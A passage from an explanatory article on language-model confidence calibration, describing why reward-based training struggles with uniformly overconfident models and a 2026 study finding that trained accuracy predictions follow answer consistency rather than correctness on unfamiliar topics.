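Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of training is also limited because it learns only from percentages the model already produces. For each question, the usual method samples a group of responses and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. If a model gives eight wrong answers, all with 95% confidence, they earn the same reward and none is reinforced, even though 20% would have earned more. This could be a serious obstacle for models that state nearly full confidence on everything, which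 most need the training.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

A model that learns to state more accurate confidence percentages may have learned to recognise its mistakes, or only to use a cue that usually accompanies correct answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish between these in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic.

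For each question, they compared the prediction with the model's accuracy and its consistency. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and consistency as how far it concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong. Consistency is 0 if a model spreads its probability evenly over four options. If the model instead puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy is only 1%.

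Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, even on topics left out of the training. On medical questions from new topics, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). When the model reliably chose the same wrong option, it often predicted that it would do well.

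On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. The arithmetic questions left out of training were very similar to those in it, so the model could learn how well it did on each kind of problem. When the researchers gave the models trained on arithmetic science or medical questions, the predictions followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

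Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, because its training text contains errors. The model has access to its own confidence but not directly to the truth, so some confident mistakes may be impossible to detect from the model's internal signals alone.

HLE's difficulty filter probably selected for mistakes of this kind, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer fails every time. Training on similar questions could still lower a model's calibration error on HLE. But if the pattern Yax and colleagues found also holds for larger models, the improvement would not extend to confident mistakes in other subjects.

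That remains to be tested. The ten models were far smaller than those at the top of HLE's leaderboard and answered without reasoning. The trained predictions also came from a small component attached to each model, not from percentages the model wrote. A model that reasons at length might sometimes catch a mistake it would miss when answering quickly, for example by solving a problem in two ways and getting different results.
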